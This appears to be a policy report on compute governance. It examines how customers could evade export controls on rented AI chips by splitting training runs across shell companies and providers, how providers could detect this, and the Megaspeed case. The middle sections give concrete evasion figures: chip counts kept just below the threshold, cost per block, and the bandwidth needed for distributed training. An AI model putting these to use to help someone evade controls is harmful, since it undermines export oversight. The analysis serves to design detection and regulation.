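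China can also retaliate, as it did with rare earths after the Affiliates Rule, or customers can turn to Chinese chips, over which the US has much less control. Some evidence of customers switching appeared within two weeks. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) cites four people who say the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. Earlier in November, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), Chinese AI companies had hurried to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before any new restrictions, which suggests that they prefer Nvidia's chips to domestic ones.

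That shift works against the aim of keeping China dependent on American technology but partly achieves the aim of limiting its computing power. Tan expects Chinese suppliers to have few chips to spare for export in the near term, so data centres in Malaysia can't easily switch yet. The objection will become stronger as that shortage eases.

On balance, the US can reasonably set conditions on chips that depend on its technology, and buyers knew that conditions existed, but it has less justification for changing them halfway through a seven-year contract with 90 days' notice. A longer transition for operators that disclose all their large customers would partly address that objection and give BIS the information it lacks.

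### Refuse, cap or share

The simplest way to handle large orders from companies in secrecy jurisdictions is to refuse service until the customer proves who owns it. Under FATF's standard, banks are already supposed to refuse to open an account if they can't complete their checks. The rule would not need a treaty or a change to the law in Cedar's home country, because Cedar can waive its own confidentiality.

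A refusal rule needs to allow for companies that nobody controls. Many honest start-ups have raised money from investment funds in the Cayman Islands, and such a fund may have hundreds of investors, none with any say over the start-up. In such cases, the provider should accept the name of the fund's manager and evidence of how the fund makes decisions.

A cap would be gentler than refusal. A customer with an unverified owner could rent up to 100 H100s, for example, which would yield at most about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. This is enough for most ordinary businesses and about a sixteenth of what 20,000 H100s can do in a month. But the owner could set up ten companies that each rent 100 chips, and because their ownership is secret, it would be hard to notice that they belong together. Refusing any customer with an unverified owner that asks for more than the cap is safer.

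Nvidia has tried a different kind of cap, setting its cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The quota limits the share of Chinese customers, but an operator that has used up that share can make new sales only to customers it counts as non-Chinese. The operator therefore gains from not looking closely at who owns a new company in Singapore. A cap on customers with unverified owners rewards the operator for finding out who those owners are.

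Shared registers would save each provider from repeating the same search. The EU is connecting its national registers, and other countries could give cloud providers similar access for large orders. Shared entries can still be false, as Britain's register showed, and the United States would have little to contribute because it has exempted its own companies from reporting their owners.

Automatic exchange between governments has the best record of the three, but it would need changes. Tax offices exchange data every year, months after the year ends, whereas a report on a three-month chip rental has to arrive before the rental starts. Governments would also have different incentives. France wants to know about French accounts in Switzerland and can offer data on Swiss accounts in France in return. China has no wish to stop its companies from renting chips, so Malaysia would have to send its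 data to the United States instead, and would get nothing in return.

Access to chips could supply the missing incentive, as the threat of a tax did for the exchange of tax information. Before the Common Reporting Standard, the US passed a law in 2010 that put a 30 percent tax on payments from America to foreign banks that did not report their American customers. Most governments then cooperated. For compute, BIS could lift the country licence for any government that makes its operators report the owners and users of every large order before service begins, and that passes on cases involving embargoed countries or unverifiable owners. The host government would see the data first and could keep the rest confidential, which would partly answer the objection about sovereignty.

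Host governments would have good reason to ask for the same reports about large compute orders at data centres in Virginia. To supply them, the US would have to make American operators collect the information. That would also close the kind of gap that weakened the tax standard, when the US pressed other countries to report and became one of the places to hide money.

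## Splitting a training run, and detecting it from usage

If a rule covers only large orders, customers have a reason to place several small ones. Bank customers have long split cash deposits for the same reason, so American rules require banks to add the deposits up. Adding up compute is harder, partly because some laws count the operations used to train a model and others count the chips that a data centre supplies.

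### Who has to report a training run

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered owners of clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre, which takes about 100,000 H100s. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment sent to BIS two months after they published their KYC scheme, Heim and Egan (2023) supported the 10²⁶ threshold because it excluded existing models but would cover the next generation.

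In September 2024, BIS proposed making US developers' reports quarterly. The reports would have covered any run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked Biden's order four months later, and BIS seems never to have issued a final rule.

Commerce's January 2024 proposal would have given cloud providers 15 days to report transactions involving large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty extended to transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, so it would have covered Alder renting chips for a hidden foreign laboratory if the cloud provider knew about the laboratory. Heim and Egan had already asked Commerce to include models that were dangerous in other ways.

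The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that a model will reach it. According to the Act's preamble, training takes so much planning that developers will know before they finish whether a model will reach the threshold.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They mainly require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and neither requires a report on the training run.

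| Measure | Threshold | Who reports, and when | What it adds together | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Developer, on an ongoing basis | Compute used for the model | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal (January 2024) | Left to Commerce; initially 10²⁶ under the order | Cloud provider, within 15 days | Compute used for the model | Apparently never final |
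| BIS proposal (September 2024) | 10²⁶ | Developer, quarterly, including planned runs | Compute used for the model | Apparently never final |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer, within two weeks | All compute used for the model | Applies since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No report on the run itself | Compute used for the model, including later fine-tuning; affiliates' revenue | In force since January 2026 |
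| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | No report on the run itself | Much the same as SB 53 | Due to take effect January 2027 |

The two state laws combine affiliates' revenue only to decide whether a developer is large, meaning that the group's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This stops a big company from avoiding the stricter duties by moving its model into a subsidiary with no income, but it doesn't cover a state-funded institute with no revenue.

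Of the laws in the table that are now in force, only the AI Act requires notice of a large training run, and it relies on the developer to give that notice. A laboratory that rented its chips through Alder is unlikely to notify the Commission, and it may have no duty to if it never offers the model in Europe. None of these laws requires a report from the company that runs the chips.

### Deposits under $10,000

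American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000. Some customers tried to avoid these reports by splitting their cash into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, even if the customer earned the money honestly.

A bank must also treat several cash deposits as a single transaction if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day, even if the customer used different branches.

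In 2012 guidance, FinCEN told banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses with the same owner are independent, and to combine their deposits if they turn out not to be. Its signs of dependence include shared staff, shared premises, and repeated use of one company's account to pay another's bills. The test is useful for compute because it is based on how the companies behave, which doesn't change when a nominee is listed as the owner.

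The banking rule has two gaps that matter more for compute. It adds up cash deposits over only one day, so $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday do not trigger a report, and it applies to each bank separately. Banks partly cover these gaps with suspicious-activity reports, but many of those are false alarms. A training run can last for months and use several providers, so a copy of the cash rule would miss most of what a rule-maker wants to catch.

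The crime of structuring has a rough equivalent in export control. The export regulations prohibit any action taken with intent to evade them, so a customer that divides an order to keep an operator below the threshold in § 744.24 may be violating them. Someone would first have to notice that the orders were connected, and prosecutors would then have to prove the intent.

### How many small orders make a large run

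A group of 758 H100s, each performing about 990 trillion operations a second, stays just under the § 744.24 threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's account of a rule BIS has since rescinded, implies almost the same figure by equating 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Under the regulations as reproduced on CustomsMobile in August 2026, licence applicants must already add up the TPP of every chip in an item.

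Chips never sustain their rated speed through a training run, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 40 percent of that speed, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations in that time therefore needs about 29,000 H100s, or 39 blocks of 758.

At $2 per chip-hour, each block would cost about $3.6 million and the whole run about $140 million. Registering 39 shell companies would add almost nothing to that, but it would be much harder to find 39 bank accounts, 39 believable businesses and enough people to answer the providers' questions.

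A customer could also rent one block of 758 H100s and train for longer. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years, by which time the model would be long out of date, but reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ would take about 386 days. Waiting is therefore little use for training a frontier model, but practical for training a weaker one.

These figures depend on the number format. TPP accounts for the bit length of a chip's operations, so an H100 has the same TPP at 16 bits as at 8 bits, where it runs twice as fast. A threshold in operations doesn't account for bit length. A developer who trained entirely in 8-bit numbers and still got 40 percent of the rated speed would need only 20 blocks to reach 10²⁶ operations.

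### What § 744.24 adds together

Suppose 39 companies headquartered in Shanghai each rent 758 H100s in the same building in Norway. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, the operator adds up the compute it supplies to all such companies. The total is about 468 million TPP, almost 39 times the threshold, so the operator needs a licence for the chips. It does not have to discover that the companies are working together, which is the hardest part of a bank's job in dealing with structured deposits.

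This protection depends on BIS confirming that the threshold applies to all such customers together. If each of the 39 companies had its own allowance, splitting an order would be very easy.

Moving some of the companies to another building doesn't necessarily help them either, because the count covers "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked, including through digital links, to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A cloud company with connected sites across Europe would have to add up its Chinese customers at all of them.

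A customer can still benefit from splitting an order across sites that are not linked, most obviously those of competing operators. If the order were split among 39 operators, each could supply 758 H100s without a licence under § 744.24. An operator near the threshold also has a reason to keep its own sites unconnected. The definition seems to refer to the operator's network, and it is unclear how it applies when a customer uses its own software to connect different companies' sites. BIS could specify that sites used for the same training run count as linked, but an operator unaware of the other sites would still have no reason to apply for a licence.

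The other way to benefit is to hide the link to China. An operator counts a company toward the total only if it recognises that the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country. If all 39 companies appear to be European, the operator's total is zero, even if they occupy the same building.

### Training one model in many places

Splitting an order helps only if the separate blocks can train one model together. In conventional training, groups of chips work on different pieces of data and then combine their results, usually every few seconds. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes doing this across several data centres, but Google has its own fast network between them. A customer behind 39 shell companies would have to use ordinary commercial connections.

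Researchers have greatly reduced the traffic between sites. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their copies. For a model with 400 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, each site sends and receives 800 gigabytes per exchange. If a step takes ten seconds, exchanging after every 500 steps instead of every step reduces the average bandwidth needed in each direction from about 640 gigabits a second to about 1.3 gigabits a second.

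*Streaming DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2025) sends the model in parts while training continues, and compresses what it sends. In tests, models with up to a few billion parameters reached similar quality to conventionally trained ones with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In April 2026, Google DeepMind described a further version, Decoupled DiLoCo, which it had used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

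Distance still slows training. Prime Intellect, a start-up that rents out compute, trained a 10-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-1 on machines in several countries in late 2024. It reported that the chips were busy 96 percent of the time when they were all in the United States, but 83 percent when they were on different continents. If a customer with 39 blocks lost 17 percent of its computing time in this way, it would need 47 blocks to finish on schedule.

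The model may also turn out worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) found that this penalty grew with the number of copies but shrank as models got larger. The experiments used at most eight copies, so they give only a rough idea of what would happen with 39.

Published runs of this kind remain far below the reporting thresholds. INTELLECT-1 used roughly 6 × 10²² operations. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. That is about 5 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but only a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. The shortfall is probably due as much to the participants' hardware as to the method, and a customer with $140 million to spend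 would have far more chips.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across separate machines than some other kinds of training. The model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, and most of the computation can go into the attempts. Separate machines can make the attempts and send back short pieces of text instead of a whole model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way in 2025 on machines around the world.

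*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that distributed and decentralised methods make it easier to divide compute below a threshold and harder for governments to detect or stop a run. It also argues that export controls remain relevant, since a divided run still needs the chips. That seems right. A rule-maker could reasonably assume that training at a few distant sites takes about a fifth more compute than training at one. The extra compute needed for dozens of sites is unknown and could be much larger, so a lower threshold helps by forcing the customer to use more sites.

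### What a provider can see without reading the data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute providers could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators by keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. It argued that providers already hold much of the information they would need, and could often estimate the size and type of a computation without looking at the customer's code or data.

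The main signals are the following.

| Signal | What it can indicate | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The largest computation the customer could have performed | A popular finished model can use just as many |
| Network layout | Training, if thousands of chips share one fast network | The customer wants room to grow |
| Power | Training, if use rises and falls together across the cluster | Some scientific computing looks similar |
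| Timing | Training, if use is constant day and night; one project, if several accounts start and stop together | Overnight processing, or contracts that begin on the same date |
| Payment source | One controller behind several accounts | A corporate group or a shared lender |
| Administrators | One team behind several accounts | An outside IT contractor |

Power use can be a fairly strong signal of training. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study, reports that power use in a training cluster could jump within two seconds by 37.5 percent of the power set aside for it. In a cluster running finished models, the largest jump was 9 percent. Training chips tend to compute together and then pause together to exchange results, while a service that answers users' questions spreads its work more evenly.

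This signal may not last. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that such swings can damage the power grid, and describes ways to smooth them with batteries, chip settings or extra work that fills the pauses. A data centre may use these methods for good engineering reasons and, in doing so, hide one of the clearer signs of training. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because a model attempting tasks in training looks much like a finished model serving customers.

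Telling different uses apart matters under § 744.24 because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* reports that the exemption covers only access used exclusively for such systems and comes with reporting requirements. A shopping company that trained a language model on its rented chips at night would therefore lose the exemption. Its provider might notice that the cluster's usage no longer fell at night, and could then ask the company why.

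Splitting a training run creates another signal, which is regular traffic between the sites. In the 400-billion-parameter example, each site would have to exchange 800 gigabytes about every 83 minutes. Encryption hides the content, but a provider that handles the traffic can see its size, timing and destination. Companies that claim to be unrelated would have trouble explaining such a regular exchange. A provider that sees only one of the sites has weaker evidence, because businesses send large files to other data centres for many reasons.

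A provider may be almost certain from usage data that Alder is training a large model and still not know whose model it is. The data is most useful for checking the customer's answers, especially if Alder has said it will serve a finished model to shops in Oslo.

### Checking where the chips are

A regulator that relies on operators' figures also needs to know that the chips are where the operators claim. In one method, a chip sends a signed reply to a trusted server, which measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down its location.

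The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install. An operator with something to hide would presumably not install it, so the check would work better as a condition of sale.

Location checks address smuggling much more directly than they address rental. If engineers in Shanghai are renting a chip in Johor, the chip is still at the location listed in the exporter's papers. But verified locations would help BIS count the chips at each site and work out which operators could have supplied part of a divided run. They would also make it harder for an operator to report 700 chips while keeping 3,000.

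### Linking 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published some of the best evidence on linking accounts to one controller. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies could not have signed up in their own names.

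The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, which would hardly stand out by itself. Anthropic connected the accounts through IP addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. In DeepSeek's case, it also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It sometimes traced the activity to particular employees.

A cloud provider has most of these signals too. Its task is easier in that a divided training run might involve 39 accounts that each spend millions of dollars, and a sales team would know every one of them. But it is also harder, because the accounts could be with 39 different providers, none of which may be able to see what the customer is computing. Anthropic saw all the accounts because they all used its service, and it could also examine what they asked Claude.

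Anthropic's figures cover only the accounts it found, so they do not show how many it missed. The companies had obtained millions of answers before Anthropic identified them. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Detection that late would do little against a 100-day rental, because the customer might already have the model.

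### Adding up by controller

The most important change would be to count together all customers that one party controls or that are working on the same training run. FinCEN's test for related businesses is a good starting point. A provider could combine two accounts if the same people administer them, the same source pays for them, or they regularly exchange model-sized amounts of data. The customers could then show that they are separate, for example by showing that they share administrators only because they hired the same IT contractor.

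A provider can do this only for its own customers, so somebody also has to compare usage across providers. Heim and Egan recommend that providers share information about customers approaching a compute threshold, to catch those who split their work among several providers. They suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. A provider would then learn that a customer near the threshold was also renting heavily elsewhere.

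This works well when a customer uses the same name with every provider, but it will find nothing if the customer uses a different shell company for each. Providers should therefore also compare the beneficial owners' identity numbers, the bank accounts that pay the bills and the administrators' contact details. A hidden party could use different ones for every company, but it would need many people to cooperate.

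The threshold for these reports has to be much lower than for a licence. If providers reported every customer with more than 100 H100s, a party trying to avoid being reported would have to split the 10²⁶ run into more than 290 pieces. Pieces that small would also be awkward to use. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in the usual way takes about 6,400 gigabytes of memory for each full copy, and 100 H100s have 8,000, which leaves little for the rest of the work.

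Heim and Egan also want Commerce to collect total usage by region every six months, including usage below the threshold. A sudden rise in small rentals from China could be a sign of splitting. It could equally mean that Chinese developers were renting chips for minor tasks to free their own chips for training. No reporting threshold for training runs would catch that. Regional totals are easy to compile, but they would count usage by a shell company in Singapore as Singaporean.

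### Adding up over time and reporting in advance

A rule can catch a small customer that keeps its chips for a long time by counting operations over a moving window, such as the previous 12 months. The provider may not know how efficiently the customer uses the chips, so it would have to assume they run at their full rated speed. At that speed, a customer with 700 H100s would cross 10²⁵ operations after about 167 days.

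Many companies that never train anything would also reach the reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Running about 320 H100s at full speed for a year is enough, and a moderately successful AI service might do that just by answering its users. At $2 per chip-hour, such a customer spends $5.6 million a year, so it could afford to explain its business once and update the explanation when something changed. A government that wanted fewer reports could set a higher threshold, but it would then learn about fewer small training runs.

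A window doesn't help if the customer changes companies. Alder could stop after 100 days, save the unfinished model and let Birch continue with another provider, where the count would start from zero. The AI Act avoids this by counting all the compute that goes into a model. Providers could take a similar approach by asking every large customer whether it is starting from an existing model, where that model came from and how much compute has already gone into it. Many customers would honestly name a popular open model, so the provider should concentrate on unpublished ones.

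Reports also need to arrive before the run starts. Under the January 2024 proposal, the 15 days allowed for reporting would have taken up about a seventh of a 100-day run. The quarterly reports in the September 2024 proposal could have come too late for runs planned at short notice. Customers usually have to reserve thousands of chips in advance, so the provider could send its report when they sign the contract. The report would list the owners, intended users, purpose and expected number of operations, and the chips would stay off for a fixed period, perhaps ten working days.

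That delay would cost some honest customers money, particularly start-ups that need more chips at short notice. Customers that BIS had already checked could start at once and report at the same time. The waiting period would then apply mainly to new companies, where shell companies are most likely to be found.

A customer can misstate its plans, and some honest customers will change theirs, so the provider should compare each customer's early usage with the plans it reported. If the provider notices a discrepancy within the first week and gets no good explanation, it can switch off the chips with at least 93 percent of a 100-day run still to go.

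## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is documented well enough to show what know-your-customer checks might have found about a real business. It bought its own chips and rented them out, so the relevant checks are mostly those that Nvidia and its server suppliers could have made on a large buyer. Exporters now face similar questions under § 744.24. The United States, Singapore and Malaysia have all investigated Megaspeed or its subsidiary. The company denies wrongdoing, and there are no reports of criminal charges against it.

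### What the filings show

The company began in 2015 as 7Road International and became Megaspeed in March 2023. Press reports describe it as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, by Ganguly (2026), uses corporate records to connect it to "historical Chinese state investment". But Megaspeed changed hands twice in 2023, and past investors may no longer have any say in it.

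Megaspeed passed to Huang Le Limited in March, according to Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026). Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, became managing director that month. She left the post in November, and Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed only in October, became Megaspeed's sole shareholder. AsiaOne reports that the same two people, a director and a company secretary, are the only officers in either company's filings.

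Many small companies share a secretary, so that is not suspicious in itself. Swiftdata's registered address is more unusual. In April 2026 it changed to a unit that an interior design firm has occupied for more than four years, and the firm's co-founder told Liang he did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed. The design firm uses the same secretary, which may explain why Swiftdata is registered at its address.

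Megaspeed's accounts show that it grew very fast. The 2022 figure comes from Tatlow and Feng's *Megaspeed's megafast money* (2026), which relies on Hong Kong media reports of Singapore government records. The other figures come from filings that Liang and AsiaOne examined.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $75 | $32.9 million | Almost $3 billion |
| Total liabilities | Not reported | $22.9 million | Almost $3 billion |
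| Revenue | Not reported | Almost zero | $294.3 million |
| Loss after tax | Not reported | $21,283 | $20 million |

Bloomberg estimated that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. In a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, Senator Cotton's office (2025) cited press reports that Megaspeed's purchases had made up nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in a year. A supplier would know a customer of that size well, even if the servers came through other companies.

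### A lender that was also a customer

In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged specified computing and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes the agreement from corporate records. It gives Apex security over these assets if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

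The pledge does not show how much money was at stake. The Financial Times saw documents showing that Alibaba lent to Megaspeed through subsidiaries in 2024, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Chip Pitch Tied to China Scrutiny as Alice Huang Cited Alibaba* (2026). People familiar with the company told the newspaper that Alibaba was Megaspeed's largest client.

In May 2026, Culper Research, an American short-seller, made the much wider allegation that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so it had a financial interest in readers believing this. The corporate records support its claim that Apex and Speedmatrix had a financial arrangement, but not the amount it suggested.

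The relationship seems to be older than the Megaspeed name. The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* cites three people who say Nvidia's sales staff introduced Alibaba to Huang in 2022, months before the chip controls began. Two of them said having Alibaba as a customer then helped Huang get bank loans for chips, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang months before US chip curbs* (2026). Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, with preferred access to chips, days after the change of ownership in November 2023.

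### Who checked, and when

The Department of Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after monitoring for diverted chips revealed suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Late that year, BIS officers inspected a site in Malaysia. They reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Somebody may have planned to send the servers elsewhere, or the installation may have been late.

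Singapore's police and customs began a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore learned that the US was also looking into Megaspeed only about four months later, on 24 June, when BIS carried out a check there.

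In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. During the on-site check that month, US agents interviewed Huang, whom both governments describe as Megaspeed's chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Singapore's police found that companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police could not tell from local declarations alone whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, so they asked the US and other governments for records. The ministry complains that Supermicro, an American server supplier, gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to US authorities produced little help.

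In February 2026, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and issued her a stern warning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Malaysia has been investigating Speedmatrix over possible diversion, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026).

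Megaspeed issued a denial in December 2025, saying that inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also said that claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked" in 2025. Nvidia's "no sell" decision does not necessarily contradict this, since a supplier may stop dealing with a customer under investigation without thinking it guilty.

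The Commerce and Justice departments have not confirmed Megaspeed's account of the BIS inspections. Their November statement describes an ongoing criminal investigation. As reported, the denials also don't give the number of chips inspectors counted or compare it with the number Megaspeed bought. Without those figures, it is hard to know how much the inspections prove.

### Diversion or rental

Investigators suspect that somebody shipped chips from South-East Asia to China, which would have broken US export controls. But Chinese customers could also have rented chips that stayed in Malaysia, and renting them was largely lawful until § 744.24 took effect.

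The evidence that Megaspeed rented out chips is fairly good. Bloomberg reported that it rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba in South-East Asia, although Alibaba declined to comment. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, Megaspeed's 2024 revenue would equal the rent on about 17,000 chips for the whole year. Even if Alibaba had used only a tenth of them, its rental would now exceed the § 744.24 threshold of roughly 760 H100s.

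The published evidence of diversion is weaker. On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three related companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule as citing a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. The rule does not state that any diversion occurred. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to contest the listing.

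*Covert Compute*, a report by the research group C4ADS (2026), uses Megaspeed as one of three examples of how restricted chips probably reach Chinese users. C4ADS found specific transactions for the other two. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million over six months, and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. For Megaspeed, C4ADS describes owners who "may have ties" to China.

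C4ADS argues that its totals almost certainly understate the problem because they include only chips named in the available records. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed's chips were among those left out. Apex's security over equipment in Malaysia seems slightly easier to reconcile with rental, since a lender normally wants its collateral to stay where a court can enforce the claim, though a lender that was also a customer might have had other priorities.

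### What each test would have shown

In the table, we assume that a supplier was checking Megaspeed before a large sale. The dates show when the information existed, but an outsider may not have been able to obtain it until later.

| Test | Probable result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Name on a US blacklist | No match, then a match | Match from 23 November 2026 |
| 25 percent ownership | Swiftdata owns everything; the person behind it is unclear | November 2023 |
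| Parent's headquarters | Singapore on paper, uncertain in practice | November 2023 |
| Financing | Equipment pledged to an Alibaba company | June 2024 |
| Business substance | Few assets and almost no revenue before the buying began | End of 2023 |
| Usage data | Unknown | Once chips were installed |

Checking Megaspeed's name against the U.S. Commerce Department's trade blacklist would have found nothing during the years when the company was buying chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that the company was still not listed on 10 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had put it on its "no sell" list. Megaspeed's website, which still described the company as an Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, might have reassured another supplier without access to Nvidia's list.

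A check on the seller might have raised questions earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed's servers came through Aivres, the Californian company that also supplied Indosat. Aivres is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the US had already sanctioned.

A name check may still miss part of the group. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. BIS blacklisted seven companies, but three of them are Megaspeed itself, its parent and Apex, so the blacklist includes at most four of the subsidiaries. The restrictions do not automatically cover the rest while the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

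A supplier could have learned from Singapore's company register that Swiftdata owned all of Megaspeed's shares, but would then have needed to find out who owned Swiftdata. Singapore keeps its register of company controllers private, and the public filings described by Liang and AsiaOne don't establish who those owners are. It is therefore impossible to say whether a 25 percent ownership test would have identified anyone in China.

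A test that also covered control would have had a better chance. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes Huang as one of Megaspeed's key controllers, and she was chief executive in June 2025, long after she stopped being the registered managing director. A supplier that met her to discuss a large order would have had reason to ask why the company's filings listed only two other people. She later misled the police about her role, so the supplier might not have got a full answer.

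The best time to ask about Megaspeed's ownership was when it changed in November 2023. Megaspeed had almost no revenue, its new parent company was only weeks old, and Nvidia was about to give Megaspeed preferred access to chips. Nvidia may have asked about this when it approved the partnership, but no published account describes what it checked.

On paper, Megaspeed and its parent were both Singaporean. The headquarters test for chip shipments took effect on 17 November 2023, the same month that Swiftdata took over. The filings include no reason for the change, and businesses reorganise for many reasons, so the timing alone proves little.

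The location of Megaspeed's management is less clear. Huang was a Hong Kong resident and was not based in Singapore. Cotton's letter repeats a press report that most of Megaspeed's executives worked from China and that its chief executive lived in Shanghai. If that was true when Megaspeed was buying chips, BIS could have argued that the company's real headquarters was in China and that its suppliers needed a licence. A supplier could have tested this by asking where the managers worked and made decisions. Published records do not establish where that was in 2023 and 2024.

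The same test gives a clear result for Alibaba, whose headquarters is publicly known to be in Hangzhou. The location did not affect a rental before § 744.24, but it would now.

A supplier could have discovered the pledge to Apex as early as June 2024, almost a year before Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. Apex, the lender, is registered at Lazada One, a Singapore building leased by Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada. That address could have prompted the supplier to ask whether Alibaba was paying for the equipment, using it or both.

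An outsider might not have known to search a subsidiary's Malaysian records, so asking Megaspeed for a list of its lenders would have been easier. The company might well have answered, because Huang and a business partner seem to have regarded the connection to Alibaba as a selling point. In early 2025, they named Alibaba as a client while seeking money for another data-centre project, according to an investor who spoke to the Financial Times.

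At the end of 2024, Megaspeed's liabilities nearly equaled its assets, yet AsiaOne reports that it used only $844,555 in cash for investing activities that year. Suppliers or lenders may therefore have provided much of the equipment on credit, or paid for it without the money passing through Megaspeed. A supplier would have wanted to see the loan agreements and find out which creditors could claim the chips or their computing time.

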